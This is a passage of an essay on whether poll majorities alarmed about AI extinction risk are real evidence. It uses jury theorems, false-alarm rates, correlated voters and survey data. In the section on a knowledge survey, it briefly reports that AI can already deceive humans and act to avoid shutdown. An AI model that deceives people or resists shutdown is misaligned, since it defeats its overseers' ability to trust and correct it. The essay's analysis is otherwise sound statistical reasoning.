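Politico's respondents were far from unanimous, but the reasoning requires only more agreement than the model allows. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a shared influence led each respondent to accept the danger hypothesis with probability 0.74, whether or not there is a danger, and that otherwise they voted independently with competence 0.51. A split of 1,300 to 454 is unremarkable under the shared influence but close to impossible without it. So the poll makes the shared influence practically certain, and the likelihood ratio for the danger hypothesis drops from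 500 trillion to almost exactly 1.

A critic of the poll needs to go further, because the drop to 1 depends on the words "whether or not there is a danger". In another example from the same paper, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay but not in Italian clay. A few potteries added the element themselves, so their pots usually test positive wherever they were made. If half of those potteries were in Britain, the chance of a British origin settles at 50% after a long run of positive results. If 80% of their pots were British, it settles at 80%, because the contamination is itself a clue to where the pot was made.

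The same could be true of public alarm about AI. If whatever produced the alarm is four times as likely to occur when the danger is real as when it isn't, finding that alarm in a poll has a likelihood ratio of about 4. If it's equally likely either way, the ratio is 1. If the alarm tends to be greater when AI is safe, the poll is evidence against the danger. We can't determine which of these is right from the size of the majority.

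### What the absurd result discredits

The algebra behind the margin formula is correct, so an unacceptable result must come from the assumptions. The formula assumes that everyone has the same competence, that this competence is above one half whether or not there is a danger, and that the answers are independent. The poll gives strong reason to think that at least one of these assumptions is false. The calculation therefore illustrates the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's argument against premises that make large crowds infallible.

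The majority can still be evidence even if the jury theorem's assumptions fail. It would be worthless only if the respondents would have been just as likely to answer as they did if there were no danger, and rejecting the assumptions does not establish that. The respondents might have some ability to notice a real danger but share so much of their information that all their answers together are worth very few independent ones. If the whole poll carried only the weight of a two-vote margin among independent people with competence 0.6, its likelihood ratio would be 2.25. A reader who began at 1% would move to about 2.2%, and one who began at 20% would move to 36%.

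Those are sensible changes of mind, but the failure of the formula neither supports them nor rules them out. To estimate the real ratio, we need to know how likely such a majority would be if AI were dangerous and how likely it would be if AI were safe. The jury theorem gets both figures from an assumption that is wrong for this poll.

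## Can the public tell a real AI danger from a false alarm?

Condorcet's theorem gives each voter a single probability of being right, so it assumes that people recognise safe AI as reliably as dangerous AI. Suppose instead that every American would call AI dangerous whatever the facts were. If AI is dangerous, they are all correct and their accuracy looks perfect. But they would have called harmless AI dangerous too, so their agreement is no evidence of danger, however many of them agree.

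To judge the Politico poll, we therefore need to know each person's hit rate, the probability that they say there is a danger when there is one, and their false-alarm rate, the probability that they say so when there is none. There's no reason to expect people to do equally well in both cases. As List points out, a juror may find it easier to recognise an innocent defendant than a guilty one, and many medical tests are better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out.

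### Why the dividing line is not 50%

With two rates, a "yes" and a "no" carry different weights:

likelihood ratio of a "yes" = hit rate / false-alarm rate

likelihood ratio of a "no" = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the public has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of the danger hypothesis by 0.75 / 0.70, or about 1.07. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. A "no" moves the odds further than a "yes" because this public usually says yes. One "yes" and one "no" cancelled in the margin formula, but here they lower the odds by about 11%.

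If we assume for now that the respondents still answer independently, the 1,300 who accepted the danger hypothesis multiply its odds by about 9 × 10³⁸, and the 454 who rejected it divide them by about 9 × 10³⁵. Together, their answers multiply the odds of danger by about 1,000.

If the hit rate rises to 0.80 and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.70, the public is better at spotting a real danger, yet the same vote now counts against danger by about 36,000 to 1. Of the 1,754 people who took a side, a real danger would have alarmed about 1,403 and a false one about 1,228. The actual number, 1,300 (74%), is closer to the second figure.

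For any pair of rates, the share of "yes" answers that leaves the odds unchanged is roughly midway between them. The table gives this share for four pairs. The actual share of "yes" answers was 74.1%.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dividing line | Effect of a 1,300–454 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50.0% | 500 trillion to 1 for danger |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 72.5% | 1,000 to 1 for danger |
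| 0.75 | 0.73 | 74.0% | 1.2 to 1 for danger |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 75.2% | 36,000 to 1 against danger |

The line above which a poll result is evidence of danger can also be far below 50%. If a real danger would alarm 30% of people and a false one 20%, the line is at about 25%, and a poll in which only 30% said yes would be good evidence of danger.

Some of these models also fit the poll better than others. With rates of 0.75 and 0.70, the actual count is less than one standard deviation from what a real danger would produce. With 0.80 and 0.70, it is about six standard deviations below what a real danger would produce and nearly four above what a false alarm would. The ratio of 36,000 therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as the 500 trillion.

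Nobody knows to within three percentage points what share of people a real danger or a false one would alarm, so a careful reader would use ranges. Suppose she thinks a real danger would alarm between 60% and 90% of people who take a side, and a false one between 40% and 80%, with every figure in each range equally likely. The chance that the alarmed share falls in a one-point band around 74% is then about 1 in 30 if the danger is real and 1 in 40 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 40 / 30, or about 1.3, which raises her probability that the danger is real from 0.2 to 0.25. Polling ten times as many people would hardly change this, because the sample already measures the share precisely and her uncertainty is about what share to expect in each case.

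The ratio now depends on her ranges, and she needs some grounds for choosing them.

### How readily people expect the end of the world

Nobody can measure the public's false-alarm rate on AI directly, because that would require repeating the 2026 poll in a world where AI is harmless. The nearest substitute is how people answer questions about other threats to humanity, especially far-fetched ones.

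In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 42% were also concerned about an act of God and 25% about an alien invasion. When asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to, compared with 62% for an act of God, 36% for a global inability to have children and 25% for aliens.

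If a quarter of the public calls an alien invasion a likely end for humanity, then a quarter would probably say the same of a harmless technology. The false-alarm rate for AI would be higher, because scientists and company heads would still be warning about AI even if they were wrong, and no comparable group warns about aliens.

YouGov found another sign that the question itself produces some of the alarm. Before naming any causes, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is lower than the figure for AI alone and far lower than the 66% for nuclear weapons, even though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons also fears extinction. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific outcome more probable than the general one that includes it. Naming a cause,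 as the Politico question did, seems to bring a picture to mind.

The public does distinguish between threats, though. Only one in ten Americans were concerned about all nine causes, and 17% about none. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction rose from 43% to 61%, while YouGov found the other causes essentially unchanged. Britons seem to have reacted to a particular increase in risk rather than become more afraid of everything. This counts in favour of the public's hit rate, although a false report of a nuclear crisis might have had the same effect.

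The public also seems much less alarmed when pollsters make people choose among threats. Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. AI ranked last of the five specific threats listed, below an asteroid impact. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three causes from a longer list, and YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the question six weeks later. The table compares their results with the share who were concerned in 2023.

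| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among the three likeliest, August 2025 | Among the three likeliest, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | 35% |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 12% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 12% | 14% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% | 25% |
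| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% | 2% |

Concern about aliens falls from 25% to 2% once people have to choose, so most of those who expressed it probably held no firm belief. Concern about AI also falls steeply. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), where British adults had to name three causes unprompted, 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

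People can accept the danger hypothesis and still rank AI below other risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war and 15% from AI would rank AI second. So the 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll can't be used to estimate how many people think AI is dangerous. The rankings do suggest that many people who say yes about AI would also say yes about several other things, some of which pose very little risk.

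The time limit in a question also affects the answers. In the same 2023 poll, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, and Politico's question had none either.

Many Americans expect the world to end for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. In *The Rapture*, 46% of those surveyed said that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation will happen, including 14% of all respondents who expected it within their lifetimes. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports research by US social psychologists in which a third of people felt that the world would end in their lifetimes, whatever the cause. If all of that third would see a risk from AI regardless of the evidence, the false-alarm rate would be at least about 0.33. The public as a whole might still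 tell danger from safety, but only if the other two thirds responded to the evidence.

Differences between Trump and Harris voters give some reason to doubt that religious expectation explains much of the Politico result. In the YouGov survey, 68% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 expected the end that Revelation describes, compared with 30% of Harris voters. If that expectation were the main source of alarm about AI, more Trump voters than Harris voters should have been alarmed in the Politico poll, but roughly ten percentage points fewer of them were. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in many other ways that could hide a religious effect.

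In the same survey, YouGov asked about a specific false alarm, the claim by some preachers and social media users that the Rapture, when believers would ascend to heaven, would come on September 23, 2025. Among people who had heard the claim, 70% said they had been sure it would not happen, and only 10% said they had thought it might, probably would or definitely would. This is a low false-alarm rate, but YouGov asked two days after the date, when it was easy to remember having been sceptical.

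### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation of why people fear some hazards much more than others. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. The ratings fell into two main groups, which Slovic called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk covers hazards that people find uncontrollable, frightening, fatal and capable of killing many at once. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

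Lay people's risk ratings depended heavily on dread, while experts' ratings followed the number of people a hazard killed each year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. When Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, they gave answers that roughly matched the statistics, but they didn't base their risk ratings on those numbers.

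Extinction by AI has nearly every quality on both of Slovic's lists. It would kill everyone, nobody could control it, the technology is new, and even its makers don't fully understand it. People would probably rate it a serious risk whether the chance was 20% or one in 10,000, because those qualities describe what the disaster would be like, not how probable it is. The danger hypothesis is about probability, so to the extent that respondents rated dread instead, their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both high and close together.

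Slovic thought that lay people had a richer idea of risk than the experts did, one that included fairness and the threat to future generations, and he did not conclude that the public was irrational. The experts' measure, annual deaths, is also useless for judging the risk of extinction from AI, because the number of deaths from such an extinction will be zero until it happens. And an uncontrollable technology is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a controllable one, so at least one part of dread, the sense that a technology can't be controlled, is relevant to probability.

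The theory fits the evidence on familiarity less well. If unfamiliarity made people afraid of AI, those who use it most should fear it least. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users weren't just more anxious in general. Age may explain part of the gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI, and younger people probably use it more. Still, the poll doesn't support the idea that people fear AI because they have never tried it.

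### Does knowledge raise or lower concern?

If concern came mostly from misunderstanding, it should fall as people learn more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, tested this more directly than YouGov did. The pollsters asked 2,000 US adults what AI can already do, scored their answers on 16 items, and sorted respondents into high (24%), moderate (61%) and low (15%) knowledge groups. They then asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Among the high scorers, 79% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, compared with 65% of the moderate group and 48% of the low scorers.

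A 31-point gap is too large to be a sampling fluke. High scorers also found some of AI's benefits more persuasive, so they weren't just hostile to it. For example, 91% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

Part of this result comes from how the pollsters scored knowledge. They counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down as things AI can already do. Fewer than half of adults got the deception item right, and even fewer got the shutdown item right. Someone who already thought of AI as sinister would have guessed both correctly without knowing the research, and so would have been more likely to count as knowledgeable. Removing these two items out of 16 might not close the gap, but a fair test would leave them out.

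The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Those who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were more favourable to the technology, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. So did 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning, compared with 39% of the low scorers. Bryson Gillette notes that frequent users, tech workers and self-described experts tended to hold views like those of people with low scores. Perhaps many of them overrated their knowledge, or they knew things that a quiz about current abilities doesn't measure, or their jobs depended on continued development. I would not be surprised if all three were true of different people, but the survey can't separate them.

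The extinction question also didn't cover how likely extinction was, so people could agree without accepting the danger hypothesis. The survey makes public concern harder to dismiss as ignorance, which is useful. But it doesn't show that informed people have a higher hit rate, since they may just have read more warnings.

### How well the public forecasts AI

Forecasting studies can check people's predictions against what happened, which polls about extinction can't do. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) collected predictions from the public and from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The questions covered general events, not AI in particular. The superforecasters did better, but the public's median forecast was about as accurate as those of the best AI models of the time. A crowd without special training evidently has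 some skill when the questions are ordinary and soon resolved.

Specialists are not always much better than non-specialists at forecasting such dangers. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This is only weak evidence that the public can judge AI risk, because superforecasters are far from typical lay people.

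The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a long-term panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Introducing LEAP* presents early results, in which the experts expected faster progress in AI than the public did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If the public expected even less progress than the experts, its forecasts were further off. One would expect a public carried away by hype to overestimate progress, so the alarm in the polls probably doesn't come from an inflated idea of how fast AI is improving.

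But forecasting AI progress is different from forecasting extinction, and even the longer-range forecasts of progress are hard to check. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when the panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. It will take a couple of decades to learn from that three-year gap which group forecasts AI better.

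Short-range questions have problems too. The same survey asked about progress on a benchmark from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasts beyond that point will therefore be hard to score. The institute had also found it hard to word a question about the distant future. It had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after a critic showed that it had misdescribed a question, which asked what panellists would come to agree on, not what would happen.

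### What experience can and cannot teach

The best case for the public rests on ordinary experience rather than technical knowledge. Most adults have worked for someone who cut corners, dealt with a company that hid a fault, or been on the weaker side of a bargain. They know what tends to happen when one party is much stronger than another and nobody can hold it to account. Half the adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought that companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and the larger group in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. These are judgements about people and institutions, which a nurse or a bus driver may make as well as a programmer.

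This could give the public a hit rate above its false-alarm rate. If AI is more dangerous when its makers are careless, and people can tell careless companies from careful ones, then more people will be alarmed when the danger is real. But this works only if they react to how AI companies in particular behave. Someone who thinks all large companies are reckless will call AI dangerous whether or not it is, just as they would pesticides and food additives. Most people have also learned from experience that careless institutions cause accidents, fraud and pollution. That experience is much stronger evidence that AI will do serious harm than that it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

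Sceptics reply that nobody can learn to judge such a chance, because nobody gets feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Predictions of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because anyone alive to read the record will find only false alarms in it. The record therefore cannot show how often people would recognise a real danger.

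The argument from lack of feedback is strong, but it proves less than some sceptics want. If people have no skill at judging whether AI could cause extinction, they are as likely to worry when there is no danger as when there is, so a poll showing that they are worried shouldn't change anyone's opinion in either direction. The argument also applies to AI researchers, who get feedback on how AI systems behave but no more than anyone else on extinction. And even without that feedback, people may have some skill at judging questions that bear on the risk, such as whether companies will put profit before safety.

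Someone persuaded by the first case might expect a real danger to alarm between 65% and 85% of those who take a side, and a false one to alarm between 35% and 75%. The second range is twice as wide, so the 74% in the Politico poll is half as probable under it, and the likelihood ratio is 2. A reader who began with a probability of 0.2 that the danger is real would move to 0.33. Someone persuaded by the second case would use the same range for real and false dangers and stay at 0.2.

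## How shared sources reduce the number of separate judgements

Condorcet's independence condition rules out every link between people's answers except the truth itself, and even strangers often fail it. Politico's respondents answered online, one by one, and in a national sample of 2,064 people hardly any two can have known each other. That is not enough to make their answers independent.

Suppose two women, one in Maine and one in Arizona, have never spoken to each other but watched the same television documentary about AI. A pollster learns that the woman in Maine now thinks the danger is serious. That suggests the documentary was alarming, so the pollster should expect the woman in Arizona to be alarmed too. This inference works just as well if AI is harmless.

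The documentary is a common cause, something that influences many people's answers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several kinds. People may share evidence, as jurors do when they hear the same witness. They may share a language or a set of concepts that shapes how they see the question. They may also share irrelevant conditions, such as a courtroom so hot that nobody can concentrate. In a poll about AI, news reports supply shared evidence, and many people may picture the same chatbot or film robot when they read "AI". The wording of the question is also a common cause, because everyone reads it.

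Common causes usually make people right together or wrong together. If jurors rely on the same witness and one of them reaches the correct verdict, the witness was probably honest, so the other jurors probably got it right too. If a lying witness fooled one juror, he probably fooled the rest. A majority vote can't correct these shared mistakes, just as Galton's average couldn't have corrected for a thick coat that made the ox look heavier to everyone.

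### The effective number of judgements

Correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), here measures how strongly two people tend to be right or wrong together, given the truth. It is 0 if their answers are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. If everyone has competence 0.6 and ρ is 0.05, learning that one person is right raises the chance that another is right from 60% to 62%, a difference few people would notice in everyday life.

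A large group contains a great many pairs, however, and the 1,754 people who took a side form about 1.5 million of them. If n people answer independently, the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p), where p is competence. Correlation between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is about 89 in this case. The share of correct answers is then as unpredictable as it would be in a much smaller independent group. The size of that smaller group is the effective number of judgements:

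effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,754 people whose judgements have a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the effective number of independent judgements is about 20. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of language models that vote on an answer, and treats each team as if it had only the number of independent members the formula gives.

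As the group grows, the effective number of independent judgements approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. When ρ is 0.05, that limit is 20. The first hundred people already supply about 17, and the other 1,654 add about three. If the same correlation held across all 12,407 adults in Politico's six-country survey, their answers would still be equivalent to only about 20 independent judgements.

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, one can keep the majority's share at 74% and shrink the crowd. Twenty judgements that split in that proportion have a margin of about 9.5, which goes into the margin formula in place of 846. The result is only an approximation, but it shows how quickly the absurd figures disappear:

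| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of judgements | Likelihood ratio if competence is 0.51 | Likelihood ratio if competence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,754 | 500 trillion | 10¹⁴⁹ |
| 0.001 | 637 | 220,000 | 10⁵⁴ |
| 0.01 | 95 | 6.2 | 110 million |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Competence still matters a great deal. At ρ = 0.05, a reader who began with a probability of 0.2 would move to 0.27 if competence is 0.51, and to 0.92 if it is 0.6. The higher figure also assumes that people recognise safe AI as reliably as they recognise dangerous AI, and the surveys of other threats are a reason to doubt this. With a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70, the ratio falls from the 1,000 that independent answers would give to about 1.08.

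Correlation also makes the model fit the poll better. If voters are independent and have competence 0.51, the actual split is about 19 standard deviations from the split expected if the danger were real. If their votes are correlated with ρ = 0.05, it is only about two standard deviations away, because correlated votes are often lopsided by chance.

But nobody has measured ρ for the public's judgement about extinction. Researchers would need the same public to answer many similar questions, and would then have to check the answers. Teams of language models can answer any number of test questions, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimates their effective size from how varied their answers are. That method does not work for a single poll question, because people also agree when each person has separately seen the truth. The value of 0.05 is therefore an illustration,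 and the real figure could be several times larger or smaller.

### Following a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modelled a common cause as an opinion leader who forms a view but does not vote. Each voter follows the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. The leader and the voters are all equally competent.

Suppose the voters and the opinion leader each have a competence of 0.6, and the leader happens to be wrong. A voter can then be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly. If voters follow the leader 10% of the time, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them are right, and a large crowd still reaches the correct verdict. If they follow the leader 20% of the time, only 48% are right and the crowd gets it wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the threshold as 1 − 1/(2p), where p is competence. This is one in six for a competence of 0.6 and less than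 one in fifty for 0.51. If voters follow the leader less often than this, a large enough crowd is practically infallible, as in Condorcet's theorem. If they follow more often, a large crowd is right only when the leader is, which in this example is 60% of the time however many people vote.

A leader's influence is hard to observe directly, so it helps to express it as a correlation between votes, ρ. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that when leader and voters are equally competent, ρ is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader. A correlation of 0.05 therefore means that voters follow the leader about 22% of the time. This is above the threshold of one in six, so a crowd of 1,754 voters with competence 0.6 is right with probability 0.60. Twenty independent voters of the same competence would be right with probability about 0.82.

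The two figures differ even though both calculations use the same competence and correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* credits Kaniovski (2010) with the general point that pairwise correlation does not determine how reliable a majority is, because many patterns of dependence have the same pairwise correlation. The effective number of judgements is therefore a rough guide, and when there is a single powerful leader, it makes the majority look more reliable than it is.

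In this example, when the leader raises the alarm, about 69% of voters say yes if the danger is real, but only about 53% do if it isn't, because most of those who think for themselves then say no. Someone who knew the voters' competence and the leader's influence exactly could therefore do better than trust the majority, by working out the truth from the share who say yes. For AI, nobody knows either figure closely enough to do this.

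Karge also covers leaders whose competence differs from that of their followers. The covariance between two voters (their correlation multiplied by the variance of a single vote) is then π²q(1 − q), where π is the probability of following and q is the leader's competence. A leader who would raise the alarm whatever the facts were is always right if the danger is real (q = 1) and always wrong if it isn't (q = 0). The correlation given the truth is therefore zero, even if half the public follows. The influence instead raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so finding no such correlation in people's answers would not show that nobody had swayed them.

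*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) cites a 1994 paper by Estlund which shows that opinion leaders can also make majorities more reliable under some conditions. A majority of 1,754 people, each with competence 0.51, is right about 79% of the time if they judge independently, but 90% of the time if they all follow a leader with competence 0.9. If the scientists who warn about AI are good judges of the danger, a public that merely follows them will be right more often than one that thinks for itself, but its answers will add nothing to what the scientists have already said.

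Ladha's papers from the 1990s worked directly from the correlations between votes, without assuming a leader, and their results are more encouraging for majorities. In 1992 he showed that a majority is still more likely to be right than its average member if the average correlation is low enough, and that negative correlation improves its chances further. Negative correlation means that one person tends to be right where another is wrong, as might happen if two groups trusted rival sources with opposite biases. Harris voters and Trump voters tend to follow different news outlets, so the fact that most of each group saw at least a moderate risk carries some weight.

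In 1993 Ladha assumed that everyone was equally competent but that their level of competence was random, as if they all relied on one source that might be good or bad. The majority was more reliable than an individual under broad conditions, but its advantage shrank as the correlation between votes rose. His 1995 paper, like work by Berg, modelled the spread of opinion as drawing coloured balls from an urn. In one version, each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour, so early opinions make similar ones more likely later. A group is still more reliable than one person, but its reliability no longer approaches certainty as the group grows.

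### Sharing the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) went further than the leader model by assuming that people have no private access to the truth. The facts affect their votes only through the evidence. It follows, as Pivato notes, that if everyone relies on a small set of imperfect sources, even a huge crowd cannot be more reliable than those sources.

Suppose Americans know about the dangers of AI only through news coverage, which is either alarming or calm. Coverage is alarming with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, since frightening stories attract readers even when there is no danger. Each person then answers separately, and says the danger is real with probability 0.74 after alarming coverage and 0.4 after calm coverage.

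One "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.17. The ratio rises to 1.38 if seven of ten people say yes, and to 1.49 if 15 of 20 do. The full poll of 1,300 against 454 leaves practically no doubt that the coverage was alarming, but alarming coverage is only 1.5 times as probable (0.9 / 0.6) if the danger is real as if it is not. So the ratio cannot exceed 1.5 however many people a pollster asks. A reader who began with a probability of 0.2 would move to 0.27, as far as she moved after hearing from a single colleague with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4.

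Anyone who already follows the news learns even less from the poll. If she has seen that the coverage is alarming and taken account of it, the poll adds nothing, and its likelihood ratio for her is 1. A poll showing a calm public would have been more informative. Calm coverage has a probability of 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't, so a large poll that revealed calm coverage would be evidence against the danger by a ratio of 4 to 1.

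The limit of 1.5 depends on there being one source. If three outlets investigated separately, each as reliable as the coverage in this example, and all reached alarming verdicts, the combined ratio would be 1.5³ = 3.375. Three outlets that all quote the same executive are closer to a single source. People may also have their own evidence, for instance from using AI at work, which could raise the ratio above 1.5. But even evidence that people gather separately can share a hidden flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, whose unusual physiology may make all the tests unreliable. If everyone who tries AI at work uses the same few chatbots, and those chatbots are a poor guide to later systems, millions of separate experiences could mislead in the same way.

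### The tension between independence and competence

A defender of Condorcet might try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Once we know that the coverage was alarming, learning the answer from Maine doesn't further help us predict the answer from Arizona. Any remaining differences between the two women come from individual factors, such as temperament or how closely each was watching. Condorcet's theorem should then apply to this remaining variation.

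Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that jurors' competence depends on which cases are considered. Jurors may be right more often than not across all trials, but they will nearly always be wrong in trials where an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security film. Adding jurors in those trials only makes a wrongful conviction more likely. Making the votes independent requires holding the evidence fixed, but in some cases that evidence misleads almost everybody, so jurors can't be assumed competent in every case.

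| What one holds fixed | Are the votes independent? | Is competence above one half? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The truth | Implausible | Plausible |
| The truth and every common cause | Plausible | Implausible |

No row of the table has "plausible" twice, so no single way of setting up the problem makes both of Condorcet's conditions credible. Both conditions can hold in invented cases, but they conflict in practice because real people form their judgements from shared and fallible evidence.

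Dietrich and Spiekermann offer one argument against lasting incompetence. People who knew that they were usually wrong about some kind of question could reverse their answers and be usually right. A stock-picker who keeps records could do this. The argument gives little reassurance about predictions of human extinction, because nobody gets the feedback that would reveal the pattern.

Their solution is a theorem with a weaker condition. They hold common causes fixed, so that votes are independent, but let competence vary from one problem to the next. A competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on for every pair equally far from one half. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but "the group cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Unless competence always exceeds one half, reliability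 approaches a limit below 1 as the group grows. This limit is the probability that the facts make people more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that the facts make both equally likely.

Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but only a 40% chance on the other 30%, because the evidence on those is misleading. One person is then right 54% of the time. A majority vote is right 64% of the time in a group of 25 and about 69% in a group of 101, but never more than 70%, however large the group. Adding people cancels out individuals' chance errors but does not correct for misleading evidence.

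In the example of news coverage, the limit depends on how common real dangers are. If dangers and false alarms are equally common, the coverage is right 65% of the time, and so is the majority of a very large group. If four in five scares are false alarms, helpful and misleading coverage are equally common, and the majority is right only half the time. The theorem's condition also fails in this case, because alarming coverage misleads people more often than it helps them.

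### When correlated crowds still find the truth

Pivato's own, more optimistic theorem shows that a crowd can converge on the truth despite a good deal of correlation, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the crowd grows. Voters must also be competent on average, though their competence may decline somewhat as their number rises.

For example, suppose Americans live in households of four whose members always agree, but each household judges independently. As the population grows, the three people each person always agrees with make up a share of it that shrinks towards zero. The effective number of judgements is a quarter of the population, so it has no upper limit. Pivato proves that his condition can hold in social networks whose members do not have too many connections, and that it still holds after people discuss the question, as long as no individuals are too influential.

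Unlike local influence, national news coverage links every pair of people, so the average covariance does not shrink as the group grows. It also matters more in a poll than in a town meeting. A national sample seldom includes two members of the same household or two colleagues, so local influence hardly correlates its answers. Most of the correlation in a poll must therefore come from causes that reach people who have never met, and Pivato's condition excludes such causes.

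*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* models voters who are influenced by both leaders and neighbours. A few leaders never change their minds, while ordinary voters start with no information and repeatedly copy people they meet, or sometimes do the opposite. If voters only ever copy and anyone can meet anyone, the correlation between two voters is 1/(number of leaders + 1). With five leaders for the right answer and two against, the correlation is 1/8, so the whole electorate is worth at most about eight independent judgements, however large it is.

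The pattern of contacts between voters also affects accuracy. In the model's simulations, 501 voters had about eight contacts each. When a few voters were much better connected than the rest, answers were more strongly correlated and majorities less accurate than in a random network. When voters were arranged in a ring and met only their near neighbours, answers were less correlated and majorities more accurate than in a random network. But when the leaders favoured the right answer, majorities in every network were less accurate than if voters had listened only to the leaders.

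Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion generally improves majorities. This seems to contradict the simulation result, but they have in mind people who exchange evidence, so that each has more to go on, whereas the simulated voters exchange only verdicts. Public conversation about AI surely contains some of both, and a person learns more from hearing a friend's reasons for concern than from noticing the concern.

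### Do followers count?

Philosophers have debated the same issue in terms of expertise. According to Boyer-Kassem's *Beyond Numbers*, they widely agree that the number of people who hold a belief matters, other things being equal, but that people who did not form their beliefs independently should together count only once. The effective number of judgements makes this a matter of degree, ranging from everyone counting as one person when ρ is 1 to each person counting separately when ρ is 0.

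Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Such a follower is equally likely to repeat the guru's claim whether it is true or false. Once we know what the guru said, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the agreement of ten thousand others like him. To add evidence, a follower must be more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

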